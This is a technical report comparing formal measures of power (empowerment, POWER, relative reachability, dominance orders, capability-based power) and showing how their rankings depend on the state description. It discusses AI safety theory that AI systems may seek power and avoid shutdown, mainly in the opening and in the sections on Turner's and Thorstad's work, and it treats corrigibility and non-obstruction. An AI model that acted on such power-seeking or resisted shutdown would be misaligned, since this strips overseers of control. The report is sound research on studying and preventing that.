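# Measuring power without starting from a state representation

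## How power is measured and why the description of the world matters

A formal measure of power assigns a number to a situation according to how much an agent, human or artificial, could bring about from there. A person should score lower in a prison cell than with a car and some savings. Interest in such measures comes largely from AI safety research. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many simple model worlds most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown, so a machine may gather power regardless of what its designers asked it to do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point to another risk, that human control erodes through many transfers, each unremarkable by itself. Tracking either process requires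 a measure of power. The principal is the person whose power one wants to measure or preserve.

The standard measures of power all start from a list of the states the world can be in, and somebody has to write that list. One model of a kitchen may contain only "light on" and "light off", while another also records the position of every crumb. Two careful modellers can therefore watch the same person in the same kitchen and reach opposite conclusions about how much power she has.

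### States, actions and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives its common form, which has five parts. A state is one of the distinct conditions the world can be in under the model, and an action is something the agent can do at a given step. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function assigns a number to what happens, high for good and low for bad. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

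A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history. Because the transition probabilities depend only on the present state, a policy based only on that state can collect as much reward as any other.

The complete list of states is the model's state representation, or description. It records some features of the world, such as whether a lamp is lit, and ignores the rest. Refinement splits one state into several, and coarse-graining merges several into one. The formalism requires the present state to include whatever the next step depends on, which sets a minimum level of detail, but it sets no maximum.

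Modellers often have good reasons to lengthen the list of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the example of the goal "eat an apple after finishing the coffee". A snapshot of the kitchen can't show whether the person kept to that order. If each state also records the history that led to it, the goal becomes an ordinary set of states and the usual formulas apply. This makes the list many times longer, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed.

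### Three standard measures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure that would work for any creature or robot, because designers otherwise had to devise and adjust a utility function case by case. They borrowed channel capacity from communication theory: the largest number of bits that a choice of inputs can convey through a noisy link to its outputs. Here the inputs are the agent's actions, the link is the environment, and the outputs are whatever follows. Writing A for the sequence of actions and S′ for the result,

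empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The formula can be read as a guessing game in which someone picks actions at random with probabilities p(a) and an onlooker sees only the result. The mutual information I is the average number of bits the onlooker learns about which actions were picked, and empowerment is the maximum of I over all choices of p(a). Without noise, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, so four distinguishable results give two bits. With noise, calculating it requires a numerical method such as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

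Versions of empowerment differ in what they count as the result of the actions. The original uses the state of the world after n steps, with all the actions fixed in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole trajectory and let the person react to what she sees along the way, which makes it a channel with feedback. Others put a sensor between the world and the score. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor is a matrix that selects the components of the state that the agent seeks to control. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but its sensors cannot register where the box is, so the pushes add nothing to the robot's empowerment. Klyubin and his co-authors had already written in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that empowerment reflects the properties of an apparatus as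 long as those properties are observable.

Empowerment contains no goals at all. Turner and colleagues put them at the centre, on the view that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Each reward function R stands for one goal. Let V(s, R) be the largest total of discounted reward that any policy can collect, on average, from state s under R. Averaging over a distribution of reward functions gives

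average optimal value(s) = E[V(s, R)]

They found two faults in this number. It credits the agent with the reward of the state in which it already stands, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their corrected version, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward of the current state, and the factor in front turns the remaining total into a kind of average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, because the agent receives the same random reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbour and stay there has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but must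 return after each visit, POWER is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

Turner and colleagues think this measure suits Markov decision processes better than empowerment does. In one of their counterexamples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps n is even or odd, so it does not converge as n grows. They say that using a channel from actions to whole trajectories might fix such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' trajectory form of empowerment uses a channel of this kind.

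Reachability, the last of the standard measures, asks which states an agent can get to, and how soon or how surely. For Krakovna and colleagues the reachability of state y from state x is

Reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ set to 1 it becomes the highest probability of ever arriving. They wanted the measure for a practical purpose, which was to penalise a robot for needless damage. A penalty for losing the way back to some baseline condition turned out to be too blunt, because the first irreversible act already incurs the maximum: a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Their remedy, relative reachability, compares the present state c with a baseline b, such as the state in which the world would be had the robot done nothing:

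penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b, s) − Reach(c, s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s on the list, and |S| is the length of the list. Each additional broken vase now makes more states unreachable and adds to the penalty. This measure is close to the goal-based approach. Replacing the listed states with a set of reward functions, and reachability with the best achievable reward, gives a measure called attainable utility. If there is one reward function for each state, and some conditions on revisiting states hold, the two measures have the same sources of value.

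### Two rooms

In room A, the principal can set a lamp to off or bright. The way she presses the switch also lets her choose which of four places the dust settles in. In room B, she can set the lamp to off, dim or amber, and the dust never moves. In both rooms, she presses the switch once, and the result is deterministic and permanent. Which room gives her more power?

An outcome is a result of action, described only as finely as the measure requires. If we describe outcomes by the lamp setting alone, room A offers 2 and room B offers 3, so her empowerment is 1 bit in A and log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, in B. If we describe them by both lamp and dust, room A offers 2 × 4 = 8 outcomes, so her empowerment there rises to 3 bits, while in room B it stays at 1.585 bits.

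The POWER formula removes the starting reward and rescales the rest. Because her reward is the same at every step after the press, this leaves the reward of the best outcome she can reach, and the discount factor drops out. If she can reach n outcomes with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ. POWER is the expected value of the largest reward, which is one minus the area under that curve, or 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1). Average optimal value ranks the two rooms in the same order, because it adds the same starting reward to both and multiplies the rest by the same factor.

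| What the list records | Room | Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | A | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| Lamp only | B | 3 | 1.585 bits | 3/4 |
| Lamp and dust | A | 8 | 3 bits | 8/9 |
| Lamp and dust | B | 3 | 1.585 bits | 3/4 |

Room B scores higher on both measures with the short list, and room A scores higher on both with the long one, even though the rooms and everything the principal can do in them are the same. This is representation dependence, meaning that a measure's result changes when one describes the same world in more or less detail.

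The ranking under relative reachability also reverses when the description includes the dust. Suppose an assistant might permanently move her from one room to the other. A lamp that is off counts as the same condition in both rooms, the dust in room B lies in one of the four places, her starting positions are left off the list of conditions, and γ is 1. Without the dust, the list has four conditions, one for each lamp setting. Moving her from B to A loses her dim and amber, a penalty of 2/4, while moving her from A to B loses her only bright, a penalty of 1/4. With the dust, the list has 16 conditions. She still loses two by moving from B to A, a penalty of 2/16, but she loses seven by moving from A to B, a penalty of 7/16. An assistant using this penalty would therefore prefer to put her in B if the description omits the dust and in A if it includes the dust.

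The example would still work if the dust had only two places to settle instead of four. Room A would then have 4 outcomes against B's 3, giving it 2 bits of empowerment against 1.585 and a POWER of 4/5 against 3/4. There is no natural limit to how many places a list can distinguish. With k places, A's empowerment is 1 + log₂ k bits, which grows without bound as k increases, while its POWER approaches 1. Coarse-graining can also distort the comparison. A list that records only whether the lamp is lit merges dim with amber, which leaves two outcomes in each room and turns B's lead into a tie.

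Whether the dust matters depends on what the person in the room wants to do. It does not matter to somebody who wants to read, but it may matter more than the lamp to somebody varnishing a table, and none of the three formulas contains anything that could distinguish the two people. Dismissing irrelevant features also gets harder in larger worlds, where nobody can inspect every feature by hand. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant that maximises empowerment could then prefer an arrangement that gives a person wide influence over details irrelevant to every goal she might hold, instead of one that would let her attain all of those goals. Adding more such details can widen the gap between the two arrangements without limit.

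The example assumes that the principal knows how to steer the dust. Empowerment, POWER and reachability all take a maximum, so they count outcomes that the agent would never discover how to reach. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. They offer a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible one. If the principal knows only one way of pressing for each lamp setting, this variant gives her 2/3 in room A even with dust on the list, and room B still ranks higher. The reversal returns once she learns to steer the dust.

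### Renaming, refining and the demand for neutrality

Not every change of description has such effects. Swapping the labels "off" and "bright", and changing nothing else, only renames the states. There are still two outcomes, so empowerment does not change. POWER does not change either if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, because swapping the two states' rewards leaves the joint distribution the same.

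Lopsided distributions require more care. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that puts all its reward on a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER. They therefore consider every relabelling of a distribution. If the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, then for any bounded distribution, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the first state as favour the second. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

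A relabelling keeps the list the same length, though, so it cannot turn two lamp settings into eight combinations of lamp and dust. The theorem's ranking can therefore change when the description is refined. On the short list, the theorem ranks room B above room A for most distributions, because B's three outcomes contain a copy of A's two. On the long list, A's eight outcomes contain a copy of B's three, so the ranking reverses.

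The problem with POWER comes from giving every listed state its own reward draw. This treats all states alike, but splitting a state gives the room it belongs to extra draws. If a modeller instead draws one reward for each lamp setting and copies it to every position of the dust, room A's POWER stays at 2/3 however many states are listed, but this requires deciding in advance that the dust does not matter.

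Refinement can also lower a score, though not on every measure. Suppose a coin toss outside the principal's control decides whether a moth settles on the lampshade, and somebody adds the moth to the lamp-only list. Empowerment does not change, because the moth carries no information about what she did. POWER falls, because each lamp setting now leads to one of two states with equal chance. The setting's value to her is therefore the average of two draws, and averages tend to lie closer to the middle than single draws. In room A, the expected value of the better of two such averages is 37/60, or about 0.617, down from 0.667. If the random detail occurs only in room B and the list splits it finely enough, B's POWER falls towards 1/2 and below A's, even though what she can do with either lamp has not changed.

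In 2018 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, demanded that impact measures not depend on how the world is represented. These measures score how much an agent's action changes the world, so that a designer can subtract the score from the agent's reward and keep the agent from doing much harm even if its instructions are bad. Turner came to understand impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, which ties it closely to power. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks. The method in effect measures the agent's power before and after it acts.

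He required such a measure, among other properties, to be "representation-agnostic", or "consistent across ways of viewing the world". He argued that two agents who do the same things, with the same effects on the real world, should calculate roughly the same impact even if they represent their perceptions differently. He thought that his own proposal met this requirement and that relative reachability did not, because somebody must first supply a sensible representation of world states and a way of measuring the distance between them. In 2020 he added a note that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had doubted from the outset that any useful measure could be neutral about values, goals, descriptions and environments all at once.

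The demand is still a sensible and fairly modest standard. "Roughly the same" allows scores to shift a little when the description changes, but not enough to reverse the ranking of the two rooms. Since 2018 several researchers have tried to ground power in something other than a list of states. The example raises two questions about each attempt. What input replaces the list of states? Does refining that input change which room ranks higher, even when the rooms stay exactly as they are?

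## Comparing sets of achievable futures without giving them a score

Listing the dust reversed the ranking of rooms A and B because the standard measures depend on how many outcomes a description distinguishes. A dominance order ranks one situation above another only if a person in the first could achieve everything she could achieve in the second, so it doesn't require counting outcomes, scoring situations, or assuming which goals are likely.

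Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds an account of power on such an order. His question is how much power a person can lose to an AI system that only gives advice, and he requires four things of any measure used to answer it:

- It must be prior-free, meaning that it does not depend on a probability distribution over reward functions. The person has one utility function of her own, so averaging over other people's goals is beside the point.
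- It must track steering and not luck: the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the reachable outcomes already happen to be.
- It must be calibrated. An adviser whose messages change nothing has zero power, and one whom the person always obeys has the power of an agent acting directly.
- It must allow subtraction, so that a single number can express the gap between what the person could originally attain and what she attains now.

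POWER, the corrected average of optimal value, fails the requirement that a measure use no prior. Oberman thinks it also fails to distinguish control from luck, since a state gets a high score if it gives the agent a lot of reward whatever the agent does. Empowerment fails the last requirement, because we can't tell from a loss in bits what the person can still achieve, judged by her own standards.

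The philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to distrust priors over rewards in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He starts from an example by Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so their theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move freely but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

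One can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the Dreamland states are and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but thinks it concedes too much. If a large network of similar states is worth no more to the agent than one state, then shutdown being only one state is no evidence that agents will avoid it. A dominance order avoids this problem. The rooms and Dreamland each offer futures that the other lacks, so the order ranks neither above the other, however large the network.

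### Futures as points in a set

To say what "everything she could achieve" means, Oberman uses the occupancy measure of a policy. For a given starting state x and policy, it assigns to each state y and action a the number

f(y, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state y and action a at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards. This is the share of discounted time that the process spends in y while the agent does a, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent spends one step in x and then stays in y forever, x gets a share of 0.1 and y gets 0.9.

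An occupancy measure contains all the information needed to value a policy. If u(y, a) is the utility of doing a in y, the policy's discounted total is

V = Σ f(y, a) · u(y, a) / (1 − γ)

The feasible set F(x) consists of the occupancy measures of every policy the agent could follow from x, including randomised ones. It is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents or holes. State x is at least as powerful as x′ when F(x) contains F(x′).

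F(x) contains F(x′) exactly when x does at least as well as x′ for every utility function. If F(x) contains F(x′), the best future in F(x) is at least as good as the best in F(x′) under any utility function. For the converse, suppose F(x′) includes a future f′ that F(x) lacks. Because F(x) is convex, a hyperplane can separate it from f′. The hyperplane is defined by a weighted sum of coordinates, and we can use the weights as utilities that make f′ worth more than anything in F(x). So x′ does better than x for at least one utility function. Adding a constant to the weights and rescaling them brings them between 0 and 1 without changing the comparison.

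*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the same separating argument for a similar order. Its agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. Tarsney compares positions in the tree by the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can bring about from each.

Oberman calls his ranking a "Blackwell-type" order, after a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about sources of information. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) state the theorem in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. Suppose someone must make a decision under uncertainty and can consult one of two noisy channels. The first channel serves her at least as well as the second, for every utility function and every distribution of the unknown, exactly when she could reproduce the second by adding noise to the output of the first. In bothOberman's theorem and Blackwell's,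 all possible utility functions agree exactly when a certain relation holds, and one can check that relation without knowing any of the functions.

### Scores as tie-breakers

The order is only partial. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. Each can do things the other cannot, so neither ranks higher.

He therefore works in two layers. Layer 1 is the order itself. Layer 2 consists of scores, which are rules that assign numbers to feasible sets and never give a larger set a lower number. Each score needs an extra input to rank the pairs that the order leaves unranked. A distribution over reward functions yields average optimal value, and a single utility function yields the best total that one particular person could reach. Scores can disagree about those pairs, but no score can reverse a ranking that the order makes.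 The best argument for starting from the order is that a theorem proved at Layer 1 holds for every score, so a critic cannot reject it by preferring another prior.

Tarsney finds a few general cases where this comparison applies. An agent that survives could usually get whatever lottery would follow its destruction by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Both cases involve some idealisation, and he expects that real agents will "rarely if ever" face options ranked in this way, since most choices close off something that the alternatives leave open.

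Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking, however it fills the gaps, can predict which position agents are more likely to choose under every distribution of goals in which no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, and each of the rest has probability 1/6. If an outcome the agent likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, an agent that dislikes only one outcome can expect 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome can expect 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position most agents would choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

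### What a person can guarantee

An adviser complicates the definition, because the futures a person can bring about now depend on what the adviser tells her. Oberman describes its influence with a number ε between 0 and 1. At each step the person follows the advice with probability ε and acts on her own plan otherwise. Her power is what she can secure whatever the adviser recommends. For each utility function u, her guaranteed value is

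W(x, ε) = max over her policies of (min over the adviser's policies of V)

This is the value of a game in which the adviser is her opponent. Her power is the family of these values, one for each utility function, and it declines when none of them rises and at least one falls. When ε is 0, the adviser has no effect and the family gives the dominance order again.

Taking the minimum is a normative choice. Oberman connects it with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which a person is unfree if somebody could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. Suppose she has a valued task worth 1 per round and an easy alternative worth 0, and the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway. She collects 1 every round, but her guarantee is only 1 − ε, because she could not resist a share ε of the advice if it changed.

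A single guaranteed value can still reflect luck. If others keep someone comfortable whatever she does, her guaranteed value is high under a utility function that rewards comfort. Considering the whole family of guaranteed values corrects for this, because hers is low under any utility function that rewards discomfort.

Oberman proves that more influence never raises any of the guaranteed values, provided that the adviser's messages can recommend anything the person could do herself, with the same effects. An adviser with influence 0.5 can reproduce everything it could do with influence 0.2 by recommending, three fifths of the time, whatever the person would have done anyway, so its worst behaviour is at least as bad for her at 0.5 as at 0.2. With influence ε and discount factor γ, the loss in guaranteed value is at most ε/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, this bound permits a loss of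 5 out of a possible 10, so a small influence at each step can lead to a large loss over a long period.

The definition assumes that her own plan ignores what the adviser says. It doesn't cover a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Such a person has more policies available, so her guarantee is at least as high. Oberman leaves open whether her guarantee also declines steadily as influence grows.

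### Why coarse-graining cannot reverse the order

Oberman's order handles changes in the list of states well, though he does not discuss them. Let h be a rule that merges the states of a fine list into those of a coarser one. Each future f has a coarse occupancy measure h(f), found by adding up the shares of the states that h merges. If the person can still follow all the same policies, her coarse feasible set consists of h(f) for every f in her fine feasible set.

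Suppose that F(x) contains F(x′) on the fine list. Any coarse future achievable from x′ equals h(f) for some f in F(x′). Since f is also in F(x), h(f) is achievable from x. Containment in a fine description therefore implies containment in every coarser one. The same argument works with utilities, because a utility function on the coarse list is a utility function on the fine list that does not distinguish between merged states.

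Therefore, if one situation ranks strictly above another under a coarse list, refining the list can remove that ranking but can't reverse it.

Changing the description must not change which policies a person can follow. Imagine two rooms, each with a needle on the wall that points left or right at random. In the first room the needle means nothing, and in the second it shows which way the light switch works that day. A person who can read the needle has the same control over the light in both rooms. Suppose the modeller deletes the needle from the description, along with every policy that responds to it. In the model, the person can still guarantee a bright light in the first room but has only an even chance of one in the second.

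The merging must also apply to both situations. Rauh and colleagues construct a case in which an unknown condition has three possible values and a decision maker sees one binary signal about it. They blur the difference between two of the values before the condition enters the channel. This cannot increase the mutual information, yet for one utility function the blurred channel is worth 1/2 to the decision maker and the original only 3/8. Blurring the input of both channels in the same way preserves Blackwell's order.

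One set of outcomes can contain another in a coarse description but not in a finer one. For example, a room C might have the same lamp settings as room A, off and bright, but its dust always settles in a fifth place that A's dust never reaches. As before, only the final result of pressing the switch counts. If we list the lamp alone, A and C offer the same two outcomes and rank as equal. If we add the dust, A offers eight outcomes and C offers two, with none in common, so neither ranks above the other. Control over the dust doesn't put A ahead, because somebody who wants the dust in the fifth place is better off in C.

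### Two states of one process are never ranked

The comparison of A and C left out the room the principal is standing in and her starting position. Taken literally, Oberman's definition includes such details, because an occupancy measure covers every state from step 0 onwards. This has a severe consequence, shown by the following derivation, which is new to this report but uses only his definitions.

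Take two distinct states x and x′ of the same process, and a utility function that pays 1 in x′ and 0 everywhere else. Somebody who starts at x′ receives 1 immediately. Somebody who starts at x receives nothing until she first arrives at x′, after N steps, and from then on her prospects are those of a person who started there, discounted by γᴺ. Writing V for the best achievable total and Reach for the discounted reachability that relative reachability uses, we get

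V(x) = Reach(x, x′) · V(x′) ≤ γ · V(x′) < V(x′)

So x′ does strictly better for this utility function, and F(x) cannot contain F(x′). Exchanging the two states shows that F(x′) cannot contain F(x) either, so no two distinct states are ranked or even tied.

The two feasible sets do not in fact share a single future. With T as the transition function, every occupancy measure satisfies

Σ f(y, a) − γ · Σ f(z, a) · T(y | z, a) = 1 − γ if y is the starting state, and 0 otherwise

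where the first sum runs over actions a and the second over all states z and actions a. The left side is the time spent in y minus the part that arrivals from other steps explain. Anyone who has the occupancy measure can therefore work out where the process began, and futures with different beginnings are different futures.

This makes the order useless for comparing raw states. It does not rank a street corner above a prison cell, since a utility function might reward being in the cell now. It also does not rank two kitchens that differ only in the position of a crumb. The guarantee that all scores respect the order's rankings therefore places no constraint on such pairs. Turner and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in an example where they describe one state's futures as a "subset" of another's, but with "different states". Their theorems therefore compare relabelled copies,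 which brings back the sensitivity to refinement.

Starting at x′ is luck rather than steering, so it seems fair to leave it out, as POWER does. If we likewise drop step 0 from the occupancy measure and rescale the rest, the right side of the last equation becomes (1 − γ) times the probability that y is the next state. The remaining future then determines the distribution of that next state. Hence x ranks at least as high as x′ exactly when every distribution over next states available at x′, including those the agent gets by randomising, is also available at x. Later steps make no difference, because an agent's options from a state don't depend on how it got there.

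Comparing what people can reach in a single step is still a poor guide to power. Suppose the prisoner can only stay in her cell, while a person on the street can go anywhere in the city and can reach the cell by way of the police station. The two positions remain unranked, because the street ranks above the cell only if the person there can reach the cell in one step.

Oberman's own theorems avoid this problem because they compare the same state x at different levels of influence, so no utility function can favor one side for its starting state. The theorems also depend on his choice to let utility functions assign values to states of the task and to actions, but not to the level of influence itself. Otherwise, some utility function would reward being highly influenced, and the order would no longer rank low influence above high.

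### Saying which outcomes count

We return to rooms A and B and again record only the final result of the principal's press. On the short list, only A can give her a bright lamp and only B a dim one, so the order does not rank them. Listing the dust adds outcomes to A, but A still cannot give her a dim lamp, nor B a bright one. Randomising between presses adds only mixtures of these results. The reversal that affects all three standard measures disappears because the rooms are unranked under both descriptions. Since the order leaves such pairs unranked, it will satisfy only those who can do without a complete ranking.

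To get a judgement, somebody has to decide what to ignore. Suppose a room D has all four lamp settings and its dust always lies where B's does. D ranks above B whether or not the dust counts. D also ranks above A if only the lamp counts, but if the dust counts too, D and A are unranked, because D's occupant can't move the dust. Restricting the comparison to goals that a person might hold, instead of every possible utility function, has a similar effect to ignoring the dust.

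Oberman has to make such a decision when he measures the adviser's power, which he defines as the largest shift the adviser can cause in the occupancy measure. His smallest example, the one with the valued task and the easy alternative, has a single task state. If he recorded only states, every future would look the same and the adviser's measured power would be zero at any level of influence, even though the example is designed to show it taking over the person's actions. He therefore records the action along with the state.

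The top of the order also depends on how outcomes are described. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and a position that has it ranks at least as high as every other. He adds that absolute power is arguably impossible "if outcomes are individuated finely enough". The occupant of room D has absolute power over a world consisting of one lamp with four settings. She no longer has it if the outcomes also specify whether a moth lands on the lampshade, because that happens by chance.

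## Counting the goals a person could reach

A dominance order over all utility functions must account for whether a moth lands on a lampshade, because some conceivable person would care, even if someone who wants to read by the lamp has no reason to. A more modest approach lists goals the principal might hold and treats her power as her ability to attain them. This leaves out details that matter to none of those goals. However, someone has to write the list, and how they divide up the goals can determine which of two rooms ranks higher.

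### Doing no worse for any goal in a set

Turner worked out a condition of this kind, called non-obstruction, while trying to explain the appeal of corrigibility. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. He argued that people really want such a system not to get in their way, whichever of many goals they turn out to have.

He represents each goal by a payoff function, which assigns a number to every way events could end. For each goal P in a chosen set, imagine that the principal holds P and pursues it with the abilities she really has. Write V(P) for the payoff she would then get on average. The AI is non-obstructive for the set if

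V(P) with the AI on ≥ V(P) with the AI off, for every P in the set

In a small game Turner uses to illustrate this, a person chooses between donuts and dogs if the AI is off. If the AI is on, it alone chooses, and it can also pick pancakes. Any choice it makes obstructs some goal, since pancakes are worse for someone who most wants a dog, and a dog is worse for someone who most wants donuts. An AI that added pancakes to the person's options and let them choose would obstruct none of these goals.

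Whether an AI counts as obstructing a person depends on which goals are in the set. Any AI obstructs the goal "nobody ever switches on an AI", so Turner leaves out goals he considers silly. It also depends on what would have happened with the AI off. If something else would soon have ruined the person anyway, an AI that ruins her just as badly doesn't count as obstructing any goals.

Non-obstruction has an advantage over measures that count goals, because its condition must hold for each goal separately and so gives the same result whether a modeller lists "bright light" once or three times. It also protects power in Turner's sense, since the average value over the set cannot fall if no goal's value falls.

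However, like the dominance order, it leaves rooms A and B unranked. If switching on an assistant moves the principal permanently from one room to the other, she loses at least one lamp setting that was available only in the room she left. Moves in both directions therefore fail whenever the set contains all four settings.

The condition would also be too strict as a rule for building AI systems. It would forbid advice that sets a person back a little on one possible goal and helps her a lot with another, even when she doesn't yet know which goal is hers. Turner offers it as a way of thinking about corrigibility, not as a criterion for selecting systems. Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse it formally in *Human Control*, alongside "shutdown instructability", their own variant of corrigibility. They prove that shutdown instructability secures appropriate shutdown, preserves human autonomy and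 avoids harm to the user.

### How capable she is of attaining one goal

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) want a number that an AI could work to increase. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals.

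A goal is the set of states in which it is met. For example, "the lamp is bright" includes every state with a bright lamp, regardless of where the dust lies. The only requirement is that every state belong to at least one goal. The AI never tries to find out which goal a person actually has. It needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a model of how the person would behave if she held each goal.

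Her capability C of attaining goal g from state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if g holds in s

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state in which g does not hold

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

The expectation is over the next state s′, given that she pursues g as the model predicts. Applying the last line repeatedly gives C(s, g) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until g first holds. This is the reachability of Krakovna and colleagues, except that it uses a set of target states instead of a single one, and a prediction of what the person would do instead of the best possible policy.

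The second change deals with Turner's lottery, because a buyer who can only choose blindly among a thousand tickets now has a capability of about 1/1000. It also lets the measure account for people who choose badly from long lists of options. Suppose that each of k options secures a different goal, and that a person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Under the measure derived below, her power is greatest when k is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is a parameter greater than 1. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding more.

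Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from six axioms. Among other things, C must depend only on how likely each course of events is, equal 1 exactly when the goal already holds, equal 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching it, and be determined by its values at the next step. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and they choose the simplest. They say that axioms about refining the model could have narrowed the choice further but would have needed complicated extra notation.

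For a fixed goal, C already does not change when the states are divided more finely, provided that the model still predicts the same behaviour. Listing the dust splits the states with a bright lamp into more states, but her chance of ending up in one of them stays the same.

### From many goals to one number

To combine the capabilities into a single number for each person, which they call individual power, Heitzig and Potham impose seven further axioms:

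- Neutrality: individual power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, regardless of which goals they are.
- It rises continuously with the capability of attaining each goal.
- If two situations offer the same capability for some goal, the level of that capability does not affect which situation ranks higher.
- Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
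- Shifting capability from a goal she is less able to attain to one she is more able to attain increases her power.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor leaves the ranking of situations as it was.
- If two worlds do not interact, and each goal in the combined world is a pair of goals, one from each, then her power in the combined world is the sum of her powers in the two.

The first four axioms imply that power has the form F(Σ f(C)), where the sum runs over all the goals and f(0) = 0. The preference for reliable goals makes f convex, so that it curves upwards. Common discounting can leave every ranking intact only if f is a power function or a logarithm, and the logarithm and negative powers drop out because they have no value at zero, where the unreachable goals lie. That leaves f(C) = C^ζ, up to a constant factor, with ζ greater than 1. For two worlds that do not interact,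 the sum over pairs of goals is the product of the two separate sums, and F must be a logarithm to turn this product into an addition. The result, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

If a person can reach any one of k goals for certain, and no others, her power is log₂ k bits, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes between them, is worth 0 bits when ζ = 2. Each of the four goals has a capability of 1/2, so the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0.

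The paper favours ζ = 2 for symmetry. Suppose the goals divide the possible outcomes into k groups. A person who can bring about any group for certain has log₂ k bits. If one outcome happens whatever she does, she has 0. If each group comes about with probability 1/k whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. The paper suggests that because chance alone determines the group in this last case, her score should be as far below zero as total control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. This argument concerns how the scale should look and uses no evidence about how much people value reliability, so someone who sees no need for the symmetry can reasonably choose another value above 1.

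### How the count relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove a relation between their measure and empowerment for a person who makes a single choice. Give her one goal per outcome, and suppose that she always takes the action most likely to attain her goal. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, her individual power is then log₂ Z, where

Z = Σ max over a of P(s′ | a)

adds up her best chance of reaching each outcome s′. Empowerment can never exceed this number. To see why, divide each of those best chances by Z, so that they add up to 1 and form a probability distribution q. No action gives any outcome more than Z times its probability under q. The distribution that an action produces therefore diverges from q by at most log₂ Z bits. Mutual information is never greater than the average divergence from a fixed distribution, so it too is at most log₂ Z.

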